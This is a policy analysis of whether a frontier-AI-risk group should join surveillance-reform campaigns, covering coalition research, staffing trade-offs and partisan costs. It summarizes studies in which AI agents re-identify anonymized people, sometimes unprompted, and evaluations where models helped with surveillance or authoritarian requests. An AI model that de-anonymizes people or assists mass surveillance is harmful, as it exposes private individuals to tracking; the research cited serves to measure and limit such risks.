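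The signers also said that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". By a rough count, twelve of the 20 organizations work mainly on other issues, among them Consumer Reports, the campaign finance group Issue One and the Institute for Family Studies. Groups with no background in AI safety will evidently endorse frontier AI rules in strong terms. A board will want to know whether surveillance work contributed to these endorsements.

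| Organizations | Section 702 letter, March 19 | Frontier AI letter, September 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Secure AI, Encode, Future of Life Institute | Signed | Signed |
| Common Cause, Demand Progress, Public Knowledge | Signed | Signed (Demand Progress through its action arm) |
| ACLU, Brennan Center for Justice, CDT, EPIC | Signed | Absent |
| AI Now Institute, Data & Society, Project On Government Oversight | Signed | Absent |
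| ARI, CAIS Action Fund | Absent | Signed |
| Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Issue One, Public Citizen | Absent | Signed |
| EFF | Absent | Absent |

Besides the three frontier-risk groups, 130 organizations signed in March, and three of them (about 2 percent) signed again in September, when the subject was frontier AI. None of the best-known civil liberties groups signed the second time, and neither did the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Consumer Federation of America's copy of the June letter on Section 702 lists ARI alongside the Brennan Center and CDT, but of those three, only ARI signed in September. The other two may have declined or may not have been asked.

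Even the three that signed both letters are weak evidence that the surveillance letter won them over, because some had other ties to frontier-risk groups. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a bill that included a three-year ban on state laws governing the development of AI models, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. According to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, ARI had spent the previous month gathering thousands of petitions against preemption from Massachusetts voters, together with Demand Progress, Public Citizen, Design It For Us, Encode and Massachusetts Indivisible. Counting ARI, five of these six groups signed the September letter, which asks the Senate to protect state laws, but only Demand Progress and Encode had signed the March surveillance letter. In this small sample, work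 on preemption predicts a September signature far better than work on surveillance does.

The order of events leaves some room for doubt. The preemption campaign came after the March letter, so people who met over Section 702 may have gone on to work together in Massachusetts. Common Cause had already written to Congress with the Alliance for Secure AI in February, but that letter also concerned surveillance and the Pentagon. Some groups may also have been returning favors. Three frontier-risk groups signed the March letter, which Demand Progress convened, and six months later Demand Progress's action arm signed theirs, though the March letter's other convener, the Project On Government Oversight, did not.

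The September signers began with events from the summer, citing a wave of incidents involving AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers. That news could have persuaded Common Cause or Public Knowledge even without a joint letter on data brokers.

The CAIS Action Fund's case suggests that a group can gain allies without taking positions on surveillance. It co-signed with Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, though it had signed none of the surveillance documents of the previous winter and spring. Nine organizations outside AI safety that were not on the March letter also signed. The example group could probably have gained these co-signers without taking a surveillance position, and nobody has yet shown that taking one is enough to bring in the ACLU or CDT.

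### The debate over broad coalitions

People in AI safety disagree about whether they should want such allies. Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, argued in Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money unless it joins forces with organized constituencies. McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centers "symptoms" of a small, unaccountable set of investors and executives concentrating power in their companies. The commentator Anton Leicht, by contrast, fears an "omnicause", a movement so eager to address everyone's worries that extinction drops out of whatever legislation passes. Leicht thinks the field's real assets are its experts' credibility and a mild public preference for regulation, and that a clumsy popular movement could damage both.

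McCoy is right that extinction draws few people to protests. PauseAI's largest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, reports a randomized trial from March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction made them least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise found in a message test with 1,063 people that concern rises when the harm is closer to people's own lives.

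But the harms that Trippenbach and colleagues emphasize are lost work, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Their results favor talking about present harms in general, and a group that followed them would more naturally start with jobs than with Section 702. The results also concern the public's willingness to act, while a board considering a letter is choosing partners among professional advocates.

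The September letter is some evidence against Leicht's fear. Its twelve signers from outside AI safety did not crowd out the frontier rules. Child safety and whistleblower protections appear near the end, as further measures that deserve attention, and surveillance does not appear. Dilution may still come later, when senators start trading provisions and each organization has to decide which one it would give up, with Common Sense Media presumably fighting hardest for child safety.

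The imbalance could also trouble the allies who signed in support of binding AI standards, since they got nothing on surveillance in return. The standards and independent audits they endorsed also look much like the program Chen had warned against in 2023, and Chen's institute, Data & Society, did not sign. When a privacy advocate and a frontier-risk group both say that AI needs "safeguards", the advocate may mean that an agency must not have the data, while the group may mean that a company must test the model. They can still work together on a bill that does one of these things, as long as neither expects the other to support the next bill.

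Leicht's worry matters more for ControlAI or MIRI than for ARI. Legislators will not vote to halt AI development unless they believe that superintelligence could kill huge numbers of people, and explaining data brokers to them does not help convince them of that. Mandatory testing is an easier request because a senator can support it for several reasons, so allies who want it for other reasons are useful.

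### Whether broad support changes outcomes

The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz studied this last step using more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014 and a record of which organizations had publicly supported or opposed each one. He examined whether a committee took the bill up, since most bills die in committee. As Lorenz explains in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, committees favored bills whose supporters came from many industries and causes. Campaign contributions made practically no difference. Large coalitions did worse than small ones, other things being equal.

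Lorenz's explanation is that committee chairs have little time and want bills that can survive the later stages. Support from unlike groups suggests that a bill can, because each group has ties to different legislators and their districts. The pattern was stronger when the two parties shared control of the government, as they do again after the November 2026 elections.

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. Diverse coalitions got what they wanted more often than uniform ones when many lobbyists were active on an issue, but less often when few were. Junk theorizes that on issues with few lobbyists, the drawbacks of working with unlike partners outweigh the benefits. Frontier AI rules now attract many lobbyists, but a technical amendment on how companies should format incident reports does not, and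 three specialists might do better there without a coalition.

Results for federal agencies are similar. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied joint comments on nearly 350 proposed rules and found that agencies favored the recommendations of coalitions with many kinds of organization. Bipartisanship alone gave coalitions no such advantage. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, Dwidar describes a later book on about 1,700 social justice coalitions. The successful ones combined members with different specialties and had a structure that helped them learn and adapt, which a one-time sign-on letter does not provide.

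Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) describes how groups that spoke for poor people formed alliances in the years before the American welfare reform of 1996. These groups had little money, so they worked with partners unlike themselves to pool resources and pass information to policymakers. They chose their partners issue by issue. The study covers only one law, so it doesn't show how often this method succeeds, but it suggests that a frontier-risk group can cooperate on one bill without supporting its partners' whole programs.

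Some evidence also supports working on several issues at once. Washington Monthly's *How Interest Groups Really Gain Influence* (2013) summarizes a study by Michael Heaney and Lorenz of 115 interest groups involved in a 2003 Medicare law. They argue that a group's influence comes more from its whole portfolio of coalitions on different issues than from any single coalition. But the causation may run the other way, because influential groups are invited to join more coalitions. Lorenz's results on bills have a related weakness, since a bill that already looks likely to pass attracts supporters of every kind.

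If this research is right, a board should care more about the variety of interests its allies represent than about how many allies it has. Adding the ACLU, CDT, EFF and EPIC to the September letter would have added four names but roughly one new interest. The March letter had a more varied set of signers, including AFT, the teachers' union; the Law Enforcement Action Partnership; the Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank; and an order of missionary sisters. A frontier-risk group that signs a surveillance letter would probably gain more from contacting signers like these than from contacting only the privacy lawyers.

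Privacy lawyers matter more as possible opponents than as allies. Lorenz points to the failed Republican attempt to replace the Affordable Care Act. Its opponents were far more varied than its supporters, and they may have given political cover to the senators who voted no. Civil liberties groups could give the same cover to senators who dislike a bill on AI reporting, so a frontier-risk group benefits even if those groups only stay neutral.

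## What a frontier-risk group would add to the existing effort

A frontier-risk group that takes up surveillance would join people who have worked on it for a long time. ProPublica's *Center For Democracy And Technology* lists Gregory Nojeim, who directs CDT's security and surveillance project, in every CDT tax filing since 2014. An analyst who moved over from AI policy would need months to learn what Nojeim knows, and would do little AI policy work in the meantime.

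### Comparative advantage and counterfactual impact

Suppose a frontier-risk analyst can write 12 good briefings for Congress in a year, whether on surveillance or on testing AI models. A privacy lawyer can write 10 on surveillance but only 2 on testing. If both split their time evenly, Congress gets 11 briefings on surveillance and 7 on testing. If the lawyer works only on surveillance, and the analyst writes 1 briefing on surveillance and 11 on testing, Congress gets 11 of each.

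The analyst is faster at both subjects but should still leave surveillance mostly to the lawyer. In the time each needs to produce one surveillance briefing, the analyst could produce one briefing on testing and the lawyer only a fifth of one. The lawyer therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in surveillance.

Counterfactual impact also depends on what other people would have done. If the analyst writes six surveillance briefings, and EFF or CDT would have made the points in four of them anyway, the analyst has added two. Writing the six still means losing six briefings on testing, minus any that another frontier-risk group would have written.

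### How crowded the field is

EFF (2026) reported spending $25.8 million in the year to June 2025, with 121 employees. CDT spent $8.8 million in 2024; it had 38 employees in 2022, according to Cause IQ's *Center for Democracy and Technology*. EPIC is close in size to the example group, with 23 employees and $3.4 million of spending in 2024, according to Siviq's *Electronic Privacy Information Center*. The ACLU, which has affiliates across the country, is larger than the other three combined.

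The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a frontier-risk group, has far more money than the example group. FLI's *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, but $26.7 million of that was grants to other charities. Its payroll was $5.0 million, up from about $3.6 million in Siviq's figures for 2024.

| Organization | Year | Spending | Staff | Legal and policy capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
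| EFF | To June 2025 | $25.8 million | 121 | 46 amicus briefs in 2025, and its own lawsuits |
| CDT | 2024 | $8.8 million | 38 (in 2022) | Directors for surveillance and for AI governance |
| EPIC | 2024 | $3.4 million | 23 | At least four senior lawyers |
| FLI | 2025 | $46.2 million, or $19.5 million without grants | Payroll of $5.0 million | $4.4 million for legal and professional services |
| Example group | Invented | $4.0 million | 20 | No litigators |

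The gap between the example group and existing organizations is widest in litigation. EFF's *2025 Annual Report* lists a suit against the federal personnel office and Elon Musk's cost-cutting team over access to personal records, in which a judge granted a preliminary injunction. It also lists a challenge to San Jose's license plate readers. The example group could not bring cases like these with one extra policy analyst.

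These budgets cover much more than surveillance. EFF, for example, also works on free speech, copyright and the right to repair. If EFF, CDT and EPIC spend a quarter of their budgets on government surveillance, that is about $9.5 million a year, enough to employ 47 people at the example group's costs. One more person would add about 2 percent to that effort, or less if the ACLU is counted.

The field may still need money despite its big budgets. EFF spent $4.2 million more than it took in, and EPIC spent $339,000 more, so either might prefer a grant to a borrowed analyst. Smaller groups can also have influence. Demand Progress co-organized the March letter on Section 702, and its charitable arm spent only $2.1 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Demand Progress Education Fund*.

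Frontier AI policy also has money. Even excluding the grants it makes, FLI spends more than twice as much as CDT. But one donor supplied 99 percent of FLI's revenue in 2025, and PauseAI relies on volunteers, so FLI's accounts are a poor guide to what other frontier-risk groups can afford.

### One more name on a long letter

If the March letter raised the chance of closing the data broker loophole by 2 percentage points, and all 133 signers deserve equal credit, each signer accounts for about 0.015 percentage points, or one chance in about 6,650.

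A 134th signature would probably add less. A congressional aide who sees 133 names will hardly notice one more, and Lorenz's research on bills in Congress suggests that the variety of supporters matters more than their number. Three frontier-risk groups had already signed, so a fourth would not have represented a new interest.

Each name stands out more on a short letter, such as the June letter on Section 702, which had 14 signers, or the February letter on the Pentagon, which had only three. A group with $1,000 of staff time to spend on a signature should look for letters like these.

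### Evidence on what AI can do with personal data

Frontier-risk groups follow what the newest models can do, and surveillance campaigners need that information. The most relevant research concerns re-identification, which means matching a record stripped of its name to the person it describes. Data brokers often describe their products as anonymous, so how well that anonymity holds up matters to the debate on the data broker loophole.

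*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarized each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

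At the same rates, an agency that tried 10,000 accounts would pay $10,000 to $40,000 and get about 6,700 right names and 740 wrong ones. Real results would probably be worse, because the test accounts belonged to people who linked to their LinkedIn profiles and so were not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts are harder to identify.

AI is also better than older software at identifying people. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles and set their system so that 99 percent of its matches were right. It found 45.1 percent of the people, against 0.1 percent for an older method. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested AI agents on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. With the sparsest data, the agents identified 79.2 percent of people, against 56.0 percent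 for an older method. In other tests, agents sometimes linked records to people without being asked.

Removing names offers little protection. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used AI to write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people, then removed direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model setups each identified 47 to 48 percent of the subjects. They then took a sample of interviews whose subjects models had identified and masked the remaining names of places, organizations and the like. At least one model still identified the subject in 85.3 percent of them.

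Two of the five best setups used open-weight models, which anyone can download. An agency can run such a model on its own computers, where no AI company can refuse a request or monitor its use. This strengthens the case for limiting what data the government may buy.

These headline results come from text and film ratings. A test on the location records that agencies buy would be more informative for Congress, but few campaigners could run one. The computing need not cost much, since Lermen and colleagues spent less than $2,000 on their agent experiments. A group would mainly need skilled researchers and a safe way to handle the data, and a policy team of 20 may have neither.

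Frontier-risk groups did not produce this research either. Lermen and colleagues work at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and Wen and Li are at Northeastern University. But a frontier-risk group can explain the results accurately. Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted the paper by Lermen and colleagues to argue for surveillance reform, but wrote that AI does the matching "in mere seconds", although the researchers wrote that it takes minutes. The argument still holds at the slower speed, because at five minutes each, one machine would get through 10,000 people in 35 days. But an opponent who spots the error can use it to cast doubt on everything else.

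### Testing models for use in government abuse

AI companies already test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, proposed in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that they track mass surveillance similarly. Companies would build tests for the collection, analysis and de-anonymization of personal data at mass scale, and for uses such as selective prosecution. They would report as much as secrecy allowed, and at least make the process public.

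Barak imagines a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. A human auditor reads the news and may work out why the leaders chose a particular taxpayer, but an AI agent that receives one of these orders may have no way to know. Each audit looks normal by itself, so a useful test would have to cover patterns across many requests.

Academics have started on the simpler tests. In March 2026, Andy Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request for help with an authoritarian project, while Grok complied with half of them and DeepSeek with nearly 80 percent. But when Hall asked for routine changes to software whose code made its repressive purpose plain, all five complied almost every time.

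Hussain (2026) got a less reassuring result from plain requests in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, where ChatGPT gave substantive surveillance guidance for 33 of 55. Some of these requests could pass for ordinary technical work, which may explain much of the difference. *SocialHarmBench* includes surveillance among its 585 prompts, and *AuAu* (2026) tests 17 models for authoritarian tendencies.

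A frontier-risk group that built another set of test prompts would be joining many others already doing so. Fewer people are working to make companies run such tests on every new model and act on the results. Frontier-risk groups know this work well, because much of their lobbying concerns which dangers developers must test for and report. Adding mass surveillance to those dangers could be a small change to a bill they are already drafting. CDT, which has its own AI governance lab, would be a good partner.

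Tests have limits, though. A reader replying to *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* on LessWrong objected that technical safeguards without legal backing invite the Pentagon to get around them. Hall also notes the democratic objection that a private company should not decide which requests from an elected government are acceptable. Both objections are reasons to put the restrictions in a statute, and civil liberties groups have most of the expertise on surveillance statutes.

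### Contacts and spokespeople

Some staff at frontier-risk groups know people inside AI companies who could explain how agencies use a model or what a safeguard actually blocks. Such contacts are not unusual. Hall thanks a group of people at Anthropic for comments, and nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit. Insiders also don't always have the important documents, and a contact who has not seen a contract, or may not discuss it, adds little to a campaign. When Barak wrote that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon ruled out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially available data on people in the United States, a reader asked whether Barak had seen the full contract.

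This issue has plenty of conservative supporters. The libertarian Libertas Institute signed the March letter, and the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would close the data broker loophole, passed the House 219 to 199 in 2024.

Former defense officials may be more useful, because legislators often hear that national security depends on access to the data. ARI's president, Brad Carson, is a former defense official and can answer that argument from experience. Frontier-risk groups in general don't have this advantage, so the example group should count it only if it employs someone similar. It should also consider that former service secretaries and national security officials supported Anthropic in court.

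### What EFF told Congress in June 2026

A House subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on frontier models and AI agents on June 4, 2026. The hearing was a good test of whether civil liberties groups can explain advanced AI to legislators. EFF's testimony, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026), explained what makes a model "frontier", how an agent differs from a chatbot, and how AI coding tools find security flaws. It also explained why these tools make it riskier for the government to keep such flaws secret for its own use.

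Guariglia described how a model could use someone's website visits, social media activity and phone location during services to infer that they belong to a particular mosque. He asked Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act and reform Section 702. A frontier-risk group given the same time would have had little to add to his explanation.

A frontier-risk group could have added measurements. Guariglia wrote that AI could "exponentially increase" the government's capacity to track people but cited no re-identification study, though Lermen and colleagues had published one in February. The success rate and price per person they reported would have given the subcommittee firmer evidence. EFF could easily include such figures next time, so this advantage may not last.

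The sharper difference concerned AI companies. Guariglia argued that they should be free to release new models "without the need to ask the government for permission", and that securing government computer systems could effectively reduce the new security risks. Many frontier-risk groups want binding safety standards, and some want a halt to development. EFF can speak for them on data brokers, but it will sometimes oppose them on frontier AI rules. If the example group moves an analyst to surveillance, where EFF is already strong, it will have one fewer person working on frontier AI rules, where EFF may be arguing the other side.

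### One staff year on surveillance or on frontier AI rules

The example group has $200,000 for one more staff year. It can spend the year on closing the data broker loophole or on a federal law that requires testing of the most capable models. The comparison rests on these assumptions, most of them guesses that a board should replace with its own:

- Surveillance reform already gets 100 staff years annually: the 47 estimated for EFF, CDT and EPIC, and slightly more for the ACLU and others. Frontier AI rules get 50.
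- All the work on each goal together raises its chance of success by 20 percentage points.
- A newcomer achieves half as much as the average person already there, because others have taken the most useful tasks.
- The board counts only the effect on the risk of a large-scale disaster.

The extra year then adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of closing the loophole (20 ÷ 100 ÷ 2), or 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a testing law (20 ÷ 50 ÷ 2). The two choices are equally good if closing the loophole would do twice as much to prevent a disaster as the testing law would.

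Few frontier-risk boards will believe that. Bulk data would help someone seize power, but it is only one of several things they would need, and closing the loophole does nothing about biological weapons or AI systems that escape control. If the loophole matters less than the testing law, anti-surveillance work can be the better choice only if the group's employee is much more effective than an ordinary newcomer to the field.

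| Value of closing the loophole, compared with a testing law | How effective the employee must be, compared with an ordinary newcomer |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | Equally effective |
| Equal | 2 times |
| Half | 4 times |
| A quarter | 8 times |
| A tenth | 20 times |

The 20 points and the discount for newcomers cancel out because they are the same on both sides. The answer depends on how many people already work in each field and how much each law would reduce the risk. If 100 people also worked on frontier AI rules, every figure in the right-hand column would halve. Timing can also change the answer. A month of work before Congress votes on Section 702 may be worth several afterward, but the Senate is also working on a national AI framework, so this is a bad time to leave frontier AI rules.

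Gaining allies would count in favor of anti-surveillance work, but the gains would have to be large. If an employee is three times as effective as an ordinary newcomer, and closing the loophole is worth a tenth as much as passing the testing law, a year of anti-surveillance work is worth 0.03 of a point on the testing law (0.1 × 3 ÷ 10). Direct work on that law would have achieved 0.2 of a point, so new allies would have to supply the remaining 0.17, or 85 percent of it.

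Nobody is likely to do the work of 20 ordinary newcomers for a whole year, but doing so on a short task is more plausible if the group knows something the campaigners don't. An accurate summary of the re-identification studies would take two weeks and cost $8,000. At the tenth-as-valuable estimate, it would have to achieve as much as 40 weeks of a newcomer's work, which could happen if several organizations used it in their testimony. Emailing the three papers to EFF would take an hour, and would break even if it did as much good as 20 hours of a newcomer's work.

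## The partisan cost, and why immigration surveillance carries most of it

Partisan exposure is harder to estimate than staff time, because two letters that each take an afternoon to check can differ enormously in how much exposure they bring. A group that signs a letter against ICE's face scans is criticizing the president's best-known policy, while one that asks for a warrant before officials search Americans' messages is joining a cause that has had Republican sponsors for years.

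### Who sponsors the bills

In early 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Pramila Jayapal, both Democrats, signed on to a bill to ban ICE's use of facial recognition and to the main bill on Section 702. They had quite different partners on the two bills.

| Bill | Main effect | Sponsors | Last known progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE Out of Our Faces Act | Bans biometric identification at ICE and CBP | Democrats and Bernie Sanders | In a Senate committee, September 2026 |
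| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Renews Section 702 for four years with a warrant rule; closes the data broker loophole | Both parties, in both chambers | In committee, June 2026 |
| AI Guardrails Act | Bans three military uses of AI, including domestic mass surveillance | Elissa Slotkin, Democrat | Senate committee put a different text in the defense bill, June 2026 |

The ICE bill had no Republican sponsors when it was introduced. The announcement from the Office of Representative Pramila Jayapal would have made it hard for a Republican to join, because in it Senator Jeff Merkley referred to "Trump's lawless federal agents" and Wyden to "Trump's handpicked militia". The ACLU's *Tell Congress*, an appeal to voters to support the bill, also names the president. The objection to facial recognition is older than this administration. EPIC (2026) called its endorsement the latest move in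 a long campaign to ban the technology, and Merkley added that it is dangerous in any government's hands. But a group that endorses the bill does so alongside these statements about Trump. According to Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, the Senate version had not moved beyond its first committee by September.

Five weeks after the ICE bill, Wyden introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act with Mike Lee, a conservative Republican from Utah, and now described liberty and security as compatible. *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (2026), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, lists 14 endorsers. They include the ACLU, EPIC and Fight for the Future, which had also endorsed the ICE bill, as well as Americans for Prosperity, the conservative network founded by the Koch brothers, and a privacy group represented by Bob Goodlatte, a former Republican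 chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. BillTrack50 shows two Republicans and four Democrats backing the House version. Because the bill would renew Section 702, a legislator can vote for it and still tell voters that the intelligence agencies kept their program, a compromise the ICE bill doesn't offer.

Sen. Elissa Slotkin's bill would forbid the Defense Department to use AI for domestic mass surveillance, for launching nuclear weapons, or for killing without human involvement. Her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act*, begins by urging the military to adopt AI quickly and quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in support. According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Slotkin expected the bill to go into the base text of the 2027 defense bill, the draft that a committee starts from, and took this as a sign of agreement between the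 parties.

The committee finished its draft on June 10, and the Republican majority accepted rules on military AI. But the language mostly followed a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic proposals. The draft kept the nuclear ban in plain terms. The record doesn't show who wanted the vaguer surveillance wording, since Coons and Reed had written it before the committee voted, so the draft doesn't establish that Republicans will limit AI in weapons but not in surveillance.

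Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them by January 3, 2027, and their sponsors must then introduce them again. A board that receives a request after that should check the new list of sponsors instead of this one.

The argument over Section 702 divides both parties. In April 2024 a House proposal to require a warrant for searching Section 702 data for Americans' communications failed on a 212 to 212 tie, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats in favor. Five days later, 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats in the House voted to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. In June 2026 seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block an extension of Section 702 (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). According to Sledge, Democratic support for the law had collapsed that spring after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official,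 to lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies.

Some of that support has returned. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a Republican senator's plan to attach the renewal to the defense bill and quotes Himes predicting that early 2027 would bring "a very different 702". EFF and more than 25 other groups wrote to Congress on November 12 to oppose the plan. House and Senate negotiators had not settled the matter by November 18, and on December 4 *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still treated it as open.

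A group that demands a warrant is therefore opposing both parties' leaders on the intelligence committees. That is a disadvantage, though not a partisan one, especially since Himes is in line to chair the House committee. The committee's staff will probably point out that the FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Anyone who signs the demand needs a reply, such as that the count excludes everything agencies buy from data brokers.

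### How voters divide

Immigration divides voters by party about as sharply as any subject. Gallup (2025), in *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated*, found that 85 percent of Republicans and 2 percent of Democrats approved of President Trump's handling of immigration. Gallup did not ask about face scans, but most readers of a letter against ICE will notice the agency's name before the technology.

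The Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) found that 46 percent of Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27 percent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. A group that opposes the technology in general therefore starts with support from a minority of Americans, while one that opposes ICE's conduct starts with support from most Democrats and very few Republicans.

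Worry about the government's use of personal data is more widely shared, though it seems to depend on who is president. Pew's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023) found that 71 percent of adults were concerned about how the government uses their data, up from 64 percent in 2019. Concern rose from 63 to 77 percent among Republicans and held steady among Democrats. Donald Trump was president in 2019 and Joe Biden in 2023. Republicans may well have become less worried since then, and Democrats more worried.

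All three polls are older than the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and none asked about AI that combines purchased records. A group can test how its own wording divides the parties. It could survey 1,000 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats, showing half of each party "ICE should stop using facial recognition" and the other half "federal agents should need a warrant to identify a person by their face". With 500 people in each cell, the gap between the parties under either wording has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the difference between the two gaps has one of about 9. The survey could therefore detect whether the word "ICE" adds 20 points to the divide, but it would miss an effect of 5.

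Softer wording helps only if the request is softer too. If a letter talks about warrants but endorses the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, a Republican aide will judge the group by the bill and may also feel misled.

### How a position turns into a cost

In political science, a "cue" is a hint that lets people judge a proposal without studying it, such as which party backs it. If a frontier-risk group becomes known for opposing ICE, Republicans may take its support for AI testing as a sign that testing is a Democratic idea. For a group with 20 staff, the risk is small among ordinary voters, because few of them have heard of any such organization. It is more serious among legislative aides, who check who else supports a bill before advising the legislators they work for.

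Aides also control who gets meetings. The administration's treatment of Anthropic showed how suddenly a government can cut off an organization, but a small nonprofit is more likely to find that its calls go unanswered. This loss of access is hard to measure afterward because nobody announces it.

In late February Max Tegmark criticized the Pentagon's ultimatum on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. Ten days later Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI. The criticism may not have bothered DeSantis, or the arrangements may have been too far along to stop. A letter against ICE would be harder for him to overlook, since Florida requires its sheriffs to cooperate with the agency.

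Campaigning on immigration surveillance could also drive partners away. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, signed the September letter on frontier AI that ARI published. ARI and several other signers had already taken positions on Section 702, which evidently did not deter the Institute. But no frontier-risk group in the coalition had signed any of the previous winter's immigration letters, so nobody knows whether the Institute would have stayed if one of them had. If Lorenz is right that legislators respond to the variety of a bill's supporters, losing the Institute would hurt the coalition more than the loss of one name out of 20 suggests.

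The most visible cost is opponents' advertisements, and the best-known case is from the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most capable AI models. He had also worked for Palantir, the company that builds ICE's dashboards. In 2026, an arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the AI industry, ran advertisements that tied Bores to Palantir's work for ICE. Super PACs are political funds that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Bores replied that he had left the company in 2019 because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of the super PAC's donors, co-founded Palantir.

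The advertisers opposed Bores over AI regulation, but they attacked him on immigration because that issue would hurt a candidate among Manhattan Democrats. In a conservative district, the same strategists could reverse the argument and tell voters that the sponsor of an AI safety bill takes advice from people who want to restrict ICE. A group that signs an immigration letter gives them evidence for such an advertisement, which would hurt the legislator who sponsors the group's bill.

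Candidates already fear campaign spending by the AI industry. Leading the Future has raised more than $140 million (Curi, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, 2026). A former Democratic adviser told the Financial Times that it is often "easier to say nothing" about AI than to risk $20 million of hostile spending (*Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*). Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* (2026) includes a similar complaint about silent candidates. Supporters of regulation can now pay for a response, since Public First Action had raised over $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). But a legislator who risks hostile spending to support frontier AI rules will not welcome a catastrophic-risk organization adding immigration to the argument.

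The case is limited evidence. Bores had a personal connection to Palantir, which is much better material for advertisements than a nonprofit's signature on a letter with 24 others. The effect of one set of advertisements in a crowded primary is also nearly impossible to isolate.

### Experiments on taking sides

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) tested how this affected the journal's standing in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. In the summer of 2021, Zhang randomly assigned 4,260 Americans to read about either the endorsement or a redesign of the journal. Zhang then asked how much they trusted *Nature* and offered them its articles on how well vaccines worked.

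Trump supporters who had read about *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden trusted the journal much less, and their requests for its vaccine articles fell by more than a third. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Among Biden supporters, the gains were small and mostly not statistically significant. The endorsement did not noticeably change opinions of the candidates.

That asymmetry is the most relevant result for the example group. If Democrats who care about AI testing already trust the group, attacking ICE cannot raise their trust much, but it could lower Republicans' trust a good deal.

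But a board should not apply Zhang's figures to a letter about immigration surveillance. *Nature* endorsed a candidate just before an election, whereas even the harshest immigration letters criticize an agency. *Nature* is also famous, and Zhang showed the endorsement to people, most of whom would never otherwise have seen it. They answered minutes later, so the study doesn't show how long the distrust lasted. They were also members of the public, while a frontier-risk group depends on a few hundred legislators and aides, who are used to working with people they disagree with.

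An earlier experiment on issue advocacy is more reassuring. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a post by an invented climate scientist. Depending on the version, the scientist reported a finding, described risks, weighed different policies or called for action, such as limiting emissions from coal plants. Only a call to build more nuclear power plants hurt the scientist's credibility. Even on climate change, then, the damage depended on the policy being advocated.

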